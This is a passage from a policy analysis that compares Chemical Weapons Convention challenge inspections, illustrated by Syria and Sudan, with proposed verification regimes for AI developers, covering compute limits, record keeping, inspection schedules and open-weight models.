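| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns that inspectors are coming, and where |
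| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 hours | The host lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors finish, unless the host agrees to an extension |
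| 72 hours after their return | They submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

A host that uses all the time allowed can therefore keep inspectors out for 120 hours, or five days, after it learns of the inspection. Up to 72 of those hours are for arguing about the perimeter. Meanwhile, the inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip 50 metres wide around the site. They can also search departing lorries, though the host may shield some of the contents, but they may not search departing people or private cars. At a declared chemical plant, the host has only about 39 hours from notice to access.

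The inspectors report what they found and how far the host state cooperated. The Council decides whether the host broke the convention. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should pay part of the cost.

### Managed access

The site may be a military base or a commercial laboratory with secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under managed access, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe for a company's product. It can also limit how many buildings the team may open, leaving the team to choose which ones. If one of a base's 40 buildings holds the weapons and the team chooses ten at random, the team has a 25% chance of opening that building.

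A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in another way. If it covers a machine because the design is secret, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may cite national security or constitutional limits on searches, but not to hide a breach. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can report that the host refused access and offered no good substitute. A government that wants to clear its name has a reason to avoid such a report.

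The accusing state may send an observer, who can advise the inspectors but sees only what the host permits. The host can refuse the observer, but the inspection report must mention the refusal. No citizen of either state may serve on the inspection team.

### Syria

The OPCW reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use (the related procedure for reported attacks) since 1997. No challenge inspection is known to have taken place between that report and early December 2026.

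Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW soon had doubts about its declaration and received reports of new attacks. Members could have requested a challenge inspection, but they supported a series of special bodies instead. One team questioned the government about gaps in its declaration, a fact-finding mission established whether attacks had happened, and from 2018 a third team identified who was responsible. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

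The special bodies therefore led to public findings and a penalty without a challenge inspection, but they were slow. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a report published in January 2026 on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder there, injuring 35 people. Syria's new government gave them access and documents. Syria's declaration is still incomplete. Of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised since 2014, seven were resolved by March 2026. More than 100 places may have been part of the weapons programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them in the previous year.

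Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW had to delay its visit because the area was not safe, so it advised the authorities to safeguard the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day, they said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. The government promised an investigation.

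### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In April 2025 the United States announced that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024. The United States published no evidence, and Sudan complained that it had not raised the charge through the OPCW, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*.

Three African states, Mauritania, Chad and Benin, did go through the OPCW, sending its Council requests for clarification in June 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The convention gives the Council only 24 hours to forward such a request, but the first was dated 4 June and the note forwarding all three to Sudan is dated 17 June. Sudan replied quickly, and the Council had circulated the reply by 23 June, but it did not settle the matter. In March 2026 the director-general told the Council that the OPCW had received no sufficiently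 substantiated request for further action on Sudan and had no authority to act on its own.

Sudan set up its own committee, which reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons use. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes the American ambassador's call for "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW. Sudan said that it had invited American experts to investigate and that Washington had not replied. Any member can demand such access under Article IX, but the United States was asking Sudan to grant it voluntarily.

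On 5 September 2026 the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* published evidence from a large leak of documents, videos and messages. According to The National's *Bomb tests and dead scorpions* (2026), the files appear to show soldiers filling bombs with chlorine, some of it from a water-treatment plant that aid organisations had supplied, and testing them in the desert. An officer claimed in October 2024 to have made nearly 300 of the bombs. The files also suggest that the army's commander ordered that officer to "remove all traces" of the programme after the United States announced sanctions. The officer later reportedly advised the committee that found no evidence. Sudan denies having used chemical weapons.

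The experts the *Post* consulted found the material credible but said a firm conclusion would require access to sites and witnesses. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). They suggested looking for medical records at the clinic of the Al-Jaili oil refinery, where about 20 workers fell ill after an aircraft reportedly dropped barrels in September 2024.

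A challenge inspection could have provided that access. In September the OPCW told The National (2026) that clarification was still under way. Belgium criticised Sudan's answers as out of proportion to the gravity of the reports, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). On 23 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference of States Parties that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help and asked members to share what they knew, Sputnik (2026) reported in Chinese. Sudan told the conference that its own committee was dealing with the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Nearly 18 months after the first request, no OPCW inspector is known to have visited the suspected sites.

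### Why nobody has asked

Governments seldom explain requests they did not make, so the evidence for any explanation is indirect.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible but incomplete explanation for states' reluctance to request challenge inspections. A state that demands an inspection invites a demand to inspect its own laboratories and bases. But Russia and Ukraine, which are at war and accuse each other of using chemical weapons, have little goodwill to lose, and neither has requested a challenge inspection. European governments have also been willing to accuse Russia openly. In February 2026 five of them announced that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can synthesise. They asked Russia for clarification through the Council on 5 March, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia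 replied eight days later, and France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The five governments did not request a challenge inspection, though they would also have had trouble naming a place to search two years after Navalny's death.

An inspection that finds nothing would help the accused state, even if it had moved the weapons the week before. Sudan already cites its own committee's findings, and a similar report from the OPCW would be much harder to dismiss. Inspectors are more likely to find nothing conclusive when the alleged weapon is chlorine, because it disperses quickly and has ordinary uses, so a cylinder of it at a waterworks proves nothing. If the alleged order to remove all traces was real, inspectors who arrived now might find an empty hangar.

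Requesting a challenge inspection can expose intelligence, because the accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion. That could reveal an informant or an intercepted phone. The Sudan Tribune reported that Sudan told the Council it needed to see the information behind the allegations. Secrecy may explain why the United States made no request in 2025, but it is a weaker explanation after September 2026, when two newspapers published much of the evidence and any member could have cited it.

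The OPCW has sent special missions, a softer tool than challenge inspections, to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine. It visited Ukraine three times at that country's request and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a weapon of war. Governments clearly prefer missions like these, and in such cases they had little need for a challenge inspection. But the missions require an invitation or at least consent, and they have not provided an answer in Sudan.

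The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, in which case its disuse would be a sign of success, but nobody can count the violations it prevented. The attack at Kafr Zeita took place three years after Syria accepted the possibility of a challenge inspection, so the threat did not deter everyone.

Fear that an inspection would find nothing and a preference for softer tools fit the two cases best. Practical obstacles probably add to states' reluctance. In 2025 the OPCW reported that 51 members had not designated an entry point for inspectors and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies. In Sudan, inspectors would also have to travel through a war zone. Fear that the Council would block a request is a poor explanation, because blocking one would require 31 governments to vote against it within 12 hours.

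### Challenge inspections in AI proposals

The fullest AI proposal with challenge inspections comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval above 10²². The model in the running example was trained with up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 300 times the limit. The agreement aims to halt progress toward superintelligence, so it would go well beyond testing whether models can help with weapons.

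Inspectors would go wherever AI chips might be hidden. The proposal would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Challenge inspections are one of several ways to find hidden chips, along with supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored facilities, so they would have little need for challenge inspections there.

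A technical body would coordinate the checks, and an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues give special weight to each country's own efforts to verify what the other is doing, so American or Chinese intelligence would be a likely source of suspicions about hidden chips. Other countries could also join the agreement and supply information.

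The Chemical Weapons Convention's way of deciding on a request would not work in a council with only the United States and China as members. If China challenged an American site, both members would have to abstain, leaving nobody to vote. If both could vote and had to agree, the accused could veto every inspection. The right to an inspection would have to be automatic, or a neutral panel would have to decide on each request. Such a panel could also judge whether a state was abusing the process, since an American or Chinese company would gain a good deal from an inspection that delayed a rival's release or revealed how it trained a model.

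Choosing the inspectors would also be difficult. Barring citizens of either state from the team would exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models. An agreement could admit a few of them under strict limits on what they take home, or train specialists from other countries years in advance.

Managed access would also have to change. The convention lets a host log off its computers, but AI inspectors would need to examine what those computers are running. The rule that limits a chemical test to whether a listed substance is present would adapt better. Under a similar rule, inspectors could learn only whether a running model's fingerprint is in the register. If the host refused even that for a military system, it would have to offer other proof, perhaps power records showing that the machines had been used too little for the suspected training run.

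### Evidence that can disappear in minutes

Chemical inspectors can arrive late and still find evidence, because soil and concrete can hold traces of an agent long after someone has taken the weapons away. In August 2025, eight months after the Assad government fell, OPCW inspectors took a sample at an undeclared Syrian site, and the sample contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. The agent had presumably been there since before the government fell.

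Model weights leave no such residue. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a 400-gigabyte model takes

400 × 8 ÷ 10 = 320 seconds

to copy to another country, or a little over five minutes. If the developer keeps the original encrypted, it can make the file unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. The convention's five days would be ample. A guard at the gate would not help much either, because the copy fits on a drive in someone's pocket, and the convention exempts people from searches on the way out.

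Chips are harder to hide, which is a strength of the proposal by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors who found 10,000 undeclared chips would have proof of a violation, whatever the chips had been running and even if the owner had wiped them. But the host would still have time to move some, because the convention allows up to 24 hours between notice and the first record of departing vehicles. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips weigh about 160 tonnes and would fill eight large lorries. With enough workers the host might move them in a day, but it would leave behind a building full of cooling equipment and power cables, and satellite images might show the lorries. A hundred chips weigh less than two tonnes and could leave in one small lorry. An AI agreement should therefore require the recording of departing vehicles to start when notice is given, and station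 inspectors nearby if possible.

### What has to exist before the request

The register, the sealed log and the stored versions proposed for random audits would give inspectors some evidence of what a model had done. A challenge inspection also needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, because it begins with the suspicion that the developer or its government is lying.

| What inspectors want to know | Record | Who should hold it | What it could miss |
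|---|---|---|---|
| Which models ran at the site | Fingerprints and service logs | The developer, with fingerprints of the logs sent to the inspectorate daily | Replies that the developer never logged |
| What those models could do | Every stored version, with its tools and filters | The developer, in sealed storage | Versions that it never registered |
| How hard the machines worked | Power readings and the chips' own usage counters | The inspectorate, from sealed meters | Which model was running |
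| Whether chips are missing | Serial numbers, sales and transfers | The manufacturer and the inspectorate | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Whether a copy left the site | Size and destination of outgoing data | The network company | A drive in a pocket, or a very slow transfer |

The last weakness is serious because a developer could send out a 400-gigabyte model over 90 days at a steady rate of about 51 kilobytes a second, which would be hard to notice among its replies to customers.

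Most of these records need little storage. A data centre with 50,000 chips, eight to a server, has 6,250 servers. One power reading per server per second, at eight bytes each, produces about 4.3 gigabytes a day and a little over 3 terabytes in two years. Customers' prompts and the models' replies take up more space and are private, so an agreement might let developers delete them after some months and keep only the fingerprints. Inspectors could then confirm that a surviving record was genuine but could not recover a deleted one.

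How long to keep the rest depends on how long accusers take to act. The procedure itself fits within 90 days. A state that waited 60 days for clarification and five for access, then used all 84 hours of inspection, would finish in under 69 days. But in Sudan's case, the first request for clarification came 264 days after the alleged attack on the refinery, and by then a record kept for 90 days would have been gone for nearly six months. A record kept for two years would still have existed at the first request, but would have expired in September 2026, just after the newspapers published their evidence.

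The duty to preserve records, suggested above for special inspections, should therefore start when clarification is requested, cover every site the developer runs and last until the Council closes the case. Otherwise the ten days allowed for a reply would mostly give a guilty developer time to erase records.

A government might still order the records destroyed. Someone in Syria evidently ordered the cylinders destroyed after the OPCW had asked for them to be protected, and the OPCW could do little but report the loss. An AI agreement could make the loss of a registered record a violation in itself, with the same penalty as the breach the record might have revealed. This would be workable because the fingerprint log would show inspectors exactly which file was missing and when the developer had filed it. Accidental losses would need an exception, but keeping a second copy in another building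 would make them rare.

Like a random audit, a challenge inspection would probably miss an unregistered copy of a model on a few servers, because someone could delete it before the inspectors reached the site. The accusing state would probably need an insider who had kept a copy of the file, and would then have to decide whether to risk exposing that person by using it.

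## Combining the checks into one schedule

An inspectorate with all these checks available must still decide how to divide its staff among them. We can compare three possible schedules over the same hypothetical year, in which one developer releases two new base models, makes 24 post-training updates, and changes the scaffold around its models 150 times, or about three times a week.

The staff times in this schedule are assumptions. A full re-check takes 60 person-days, which is half the earlier estimate because the inspectors already know the developer and reuse most of their tests. A reduced re-check takes 10 person-days. A records check takes 15 because here it covers the developer's whole register and half a year of logs instead of a single model.

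| Design | Checks in the year | Person-days | Longest wait before a check that could find an undeclared update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: calendar | 4 full re-checks | 4 × 60 = 240 | 91 days |
| B: notices | 2 full and 24 reduced re-checks | 2 × 60 + 24 × 10 = 360 | No limit |
| C: mixed | 2 full re-checks, 6 reduced re-checks and 2 records checks | 2 × 60 + 6 × 10 + 2 × 15 = 210, plus 60 held for a suspicion | 182 days |

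### Design A: four visits a year

Under Design A, inspectors come once a quarter and fully re-check whatever model is in service. The advantages are that nobody has to decide whether an update is large enough to matter, and a developer can't avoid a visit by not reporting a change. Inspectors also see the combined effect of many small changes, because they test the model with all the training and tools it has acquired by then.

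A US bill released in draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would set up something similar. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That is half as many visits as in the schedule above, so the longest wait would double to six months.

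If a developer secretly puts a harmful update into service the day after a visit, inspectors have no chance to find it for 91 days. If each visit has an 80% chance of finding it, the average delay is 114 days by the earlier formula. These figures assume the update stays in service. Design A is worst at handling a change timed to fall between visits, since the developer can restore the old version the night before the inspectors arrive. Even if the developer is honest and releases a new base model in the first week of a quarter, customers will use it for almost three months before anybody tests it.

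### Design B: a check after every notice

Under Design B, inspectors test every base model and update that the developer declares. If the developer has to wait for the result, customers never use an untested version of a declared model, which is the strongest argument for this design. The MONITOR Act, a bill from US Senator Adam Schiff, would similarly require approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

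Five inspectors could finish a reduced re-check in two working days, but 24 of them a year would mean 48 working days of waiting. Developers would therefore have a reason to combine their updates into fewer, larger ones, which would save inspectors time but make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

An undeclared update triggers no inspection under Design B, so there is no limit on how long it could stay in service. Inspectors could reduce this risk by computing the fingerprint of the running model whenever they come to test a declared one, about every two weeks. That would catch a developer that forgot one notice or hid one update among many. Design B is weakest against a developer that sends no notices at all, which would get no visits and would look to the inspectorate like a developer that had made no updates.

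The design also leaves out the 150 scaffold changes. The browser in the running example would go untested because the weights stayed the same. Giving every scaffold change a reduced re-check would take another 1,500 person-days, over four times the original budget.

### Design C: a register, samples and a reserve

Under Design C, the developer registers every change. Inspectors fully re-check the two base models, choose six of the 24 updates at random for a reduced re-check, and compare the register with the running models twice a year. They reserve 60 person-days, enough for one full re-check, in case a suspicion arises.

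Supporters of registration would argue that it costs little and gives inspectors a record of all 150 scaffold changes to search when something goes wrong. The developer also has to prepare every update as though inspectors will choose it.

The IAEA's recent practice supports concentrating effort in this way. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency groups a country's possible routes to a bomb into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It checks the shorter routes and the more sensitive materials more often. By mid-2025 it had used its revised method to plan inspections in 45 countries, and in almost all of them the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. IAEA inspectors also try to answer several questions on one visit. Under Design C, AI inspectors could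 do the same by testing a sampled update while visiting the developer for a records check.

But Design C leaves an undeclared update in service for longer than Design A. If the records checks come exactly six months apart, a developer that makes an undeclared update just after one has 182 days before the next. If each check has an 80% chance of finding the update, the average delay before it is found is 228 days. Random dates would be harder to plan around but could leave a gap of almost a year. Two more records checks would take 30 person-days. They would bring the total before the reserve to 240 person-days and could cut the longest wait to three months, both the same as in Design A.

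Design C is weakest when the developer declares a harmful update and nobody selects it for checking. With six samples from 24 updates, a single harmful one has a 75% chance of being missed. Later versions may inherit the fault, which gives inspectors more chances to find it, but customers will be using the faulty model in the meantime. The reserve is also small. Under the earlier rule for choosing the level of a re-check, adding the browser would be enough to require a full one. If the developer added it in May, that re-check would use up the reserve, leaving none for a suspicion in June.

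### When the ranking changes

The cost ranking depends heavily on the price of a reduced re-check, because Design B needs 24 of them and Design A needs none. The table varies only that price and counts Design C's reserve as spent.

| Person-days per reduced re-check | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 168 | 222 |
| 5 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 240 | 360 | 270 |
| 15 | 240 | 480 | 300 |

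If testing one update takes five person-days, all three designs require the same total effort. If it takes less, Design B requires the least, and it makes little sense to sample six updates when inspectors could test all 24 with less work. At two person-days per update, inspectors could even add two records checks to Design B, to look for undeclared updates, and use only 198 person-days in total.

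A faster test is an improvement only if it is nearly as good, and an automatic test that takes a day of an inspector's time would miss things a specialist would catch. A sensible inspectorate would start with Design C and four records checks a year, and test more of the updates as automatic tests improved.

The designs differ by at most about six staff for ten developers. If one person works 220 days a year, Design A would need about 11 people, Design B 17 and Design C 13. A government that wanted Design B could probably afford the extra salaries, but recruiting the specialists would again be harder than paying them, and the developers would still object to the waiting.

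### Evaluators who stay at the developer

An inspectorate could also station its staff at the developer permanently. US Congress members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are proposing this in the SAFE AI Act. In an outline published on 19 November 2026, they promised safety requirements, incident reporting and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported.

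According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal or external deployment. This would cover the months when only a company's own staff use a model. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The two rival bills, including Schiff's, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

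Two evaluators at one developer would provide about 440 person-days a year, enough for all of Design B with 80 left for checking records and following up suspicions. Each re-check would also take them less time, because they would already have working accounts and know where the company keeps its logs. If they compared fingerprints every morning, they could find an undeclared update within days. But two people can't be experts in pathogens, nuclear weapons and breaking into networks, so specialists would still have to visit.

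Arms control has a precedent for basing evaluators at an AI company. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Their job was easier than an AI evaluator's would be, because a missile is too big to leave by any other route. Evaluators at an AI company would need access to its servers, and would learn far more about its work than inspectors at a factory gate learned about the factory's.

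Evaluators stationed in laboratories are better suited to domestic checks than to international ones. The US government can require American companies to admit its officials and can punish an official who leaks their secrets. Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's officials work inside its leading laboratories all year. A foreign government might accept records kept by the host's evaluators, but only if it could choose some of those records to check.

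Evaluators who spend years in the same office as a developer's engineers may also adopt the engineers' view of which risks matter, or hope to join the company. An inspectorate could move evaluators to another developer every year or two, though it would lose some of the familiarity that made them efficient. Inspectors from outside the resident team should check some of the random samples, because they would have no earlier judgments to defend.

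The draft's timetable is a more immediate weakness. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, a developer working at the pace of the invented year would release three base models, 36 updates and 225 scaffold changes. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors paid by the companies would be a weaker check than government evaluators, but they could start much sooner.

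### What a finding should say after a missed check

Any of these schedules will eventually break down because inspectors fall ill, budgets run out or hosts refuse entry. A missed check doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but if the inspectorate leaves its old finding unchanged, customers will assume that someone is still checking.

The IAEA faced a slow version of this problem in countries with little or no nuclear material. Under an arrangement called a small quantities protocol, the agency suspends many of its normal safeguards there. The original text went too far, because it suspended the country's duty to submit a first report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks in the country. In 2005 the agency's board approved a stricter text. Most of the countries have adopted it, but 13 still had the old one at the end of June 2025.

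In its 2025 report, the IAEA said it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for those countries, citing the limits on its rights and the long time since the board's decision. It lacked the evidence to give an opinion, and it didn't accuse any of the 13 of hiding material.

An AI inspectorate should use the same kind of wording, but shouldn't wait twenty years to do so. The agreement should set the date on which a finding lapses, so that no director has to choose the moment and defend the choice. Suppose inspectors examined version 2 of the model in the running example, with its browser, on 10 June, and missed the next check on 10 September. The register could then carry this notice:

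> Version 2, with its browser, gave no prohibited help when inspectors examined it on 10 June. The inspectorate has drawn no conclusion about the model in service since 10 September.

The first sentence remains true because it concerns a fixed version on a fixed date. The second prevents customers from applying the first to a service that nobody has checked since.

A further sentence should give the reason, because the consequences should depend on it. If the developer refused entry, it should lose the benefit of the finding immediately. If the inspectorate ran out of staff, the notice should record that the developer was ready for the visit. The developer might then keep selling the unchanged version for another 30 days but not release a new one. A longer grace period would let a government protect its own companies by underfunding the inspectorate.

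A clean check in December would restore the finding from December onward. It wouldn't cover the missing months, because the developer might have run something else in the meantime and removed it. Inspectors could fill some of the gap from stored versions and logs, and the register should state which weeks those records cover. If the logs are missing too, the inspectorate should permanently leave those weeks without a conclusion.

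### Objections to the comparison with arms control

Some critics doubt that any schedule borrowed from arms control can work for AI. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It says US and Chinese policy statements of July 2025 both instead treated AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap.

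This is a good argument against limiting the number of models, since nobody can say how many make a country dangerous. It is less convincing against inspection in general. The IAEA doesn't cap a country's stock of civilian uranium, and the OPCW inspects plants that make ordinary industrial chemicals. Both check what a state does with materials that have many peaceful uses. Two of the inputs on NIPP's list, computing power and chip factories, are also physical enough to inspect.

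A more serious difficulty is that a model can be copied. Inspectors who find a kilogram of plutonium under seal know that nobody else has that kilogram. But when they find a model's weights on the declared server, with the right fingerprint, an identical file may still be running in another country. Deleting a file in front of witnesses doesn't rule out other copies either, and an erased copy leaves almost no trace.

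Advocates of inspecting chips and data centres reply that somebody still has to run the copy. As Daley notes, data centres and their power supplies are visible, and once inspectors have identified them, an agreement could compel the owners to produce usage logs. A further step would be chips that prove cryptographically how they were used without revealing details of a secret training process. Scher and colleagues also focus on finding hidden chips.

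This answers the objection for large training runs and for services with millions of users, which need thousands of chips, but not for a small group that uses one stolen copy of a model to plan an attack. Chip inspections also can't show whether a declared model gives harmful help, so they could supplement the re-checks in the three designs but not replace them.

The leading country may also have no reason to accept inspection, and Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Each would lose some secrecy but be less likely to face a sudden advance by the other. That exchange makes sense if both think a small lead will be temporary. If the leader expects its advantage to become permanent, warning its rival would only weaken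 that advantage. Nuclear treaties often rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and AI may offer no such basis.

NIPP argues that China is behind the United States in foundation models and in the hardware to run advanced AI, and that it therefore gains by slowing everyone else down. An American official who agreed would see a Chinese proposal for inspections as a way for China to catch up.

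No inspection schedule can solve that problem. But the objection is stronger against limits on development than against checks on whether a model helps people make weapons. A country gives up little military advantage by stopping its companies from helping strangers make a pathogen, and an epidemic that began with a rival's chatbot could reach its own cities. The leader could therefore accept checks on misuse while refusing to discuss its training runs. It would still worry about what inspectors might learn, so it would probably insist on tests that release only a score.

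Nuclear policy specialists have raised a different doubt, about which work should come first. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Panda and his co-author McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad, though technology also limited what inspectors could do.

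If they are right, a domestic law that stations evaluators at developers should come before a treaty. Inspectors would learn what a re-check costs, and a government that can't get reliable records from its own companies has little reliable evidence to show a rival. However, a company under strict domestic rules will complain that foreign competitors face none. Meanwhile, governments could agree on technical details that don't commit anyone to inspections, such as a common format for registers.

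### What remains checkable when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. All three designs assume that inspectors can go to a developer and that the developer can withdraw a model that fails, but no one can withdraw weights once they are public. Under Design A, a developer could publish a model the day after a visit, and by the next visit thousands of people might have copies. Developers should therefore need a full re-check before they publish a model's weights, whichever schedule the inspectorate uses for other models.

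That re-check has to allow for what strangers may do to the model. Inspectors should therefore test it without the developer's filters, with its refusals trained away, with further training on dangerous subjects, and with the best available tools.

In other ways, open-weight models are easier to inspect than private ones. The developer can't secretly change a file that other people already have, and anyone can compute its fingerprint to confirm that it is the version the inspectors tested. Rival governments can test the model on their own machines for as long as they like, without asking permission or revealing their questions. This largely removes the conflict between access and secrecy that makes private models so hard to inspect.

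| Question | What inspectors can still establish |
|---|---|
| Did the developer publish the version they tested? | Yes, from the fingerprint |
| Can people now get more dangerous help from it than before? | Partly, by testing the same file with new tools and methods |
| Do large hosting companies run it with the required filters? | Yes, if the agreement gives inspectors access to those companies |
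| Is someone using thousands of chips to train it further? | Perhaps, from chip and data-centre records |
| What is a private user doing with a copy? | No, unless an informant or the police find out |

The last row shows the limits of chip inspections most clearly. A 400-gigabyte model fits on one server with eight H100 chips, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory. Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so someone could legally own the hardware needed to run a private copy.

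Records checks at the developer would reveal little about such a model, because its file is already on thousands of other machines. The inspectorate should instead use the 30 person-days that Design C sets aside for them on three reduced re-checks of the published file, each done after researchers have found a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

If one of those re-checks shows that the model now gives serious help with a pathogen, the inspectorate can change its finding and ask hosting companies and download sites to remove the file, though people who already have a copy will keep it. It can also tell companies that sell synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment which materials to watch for.
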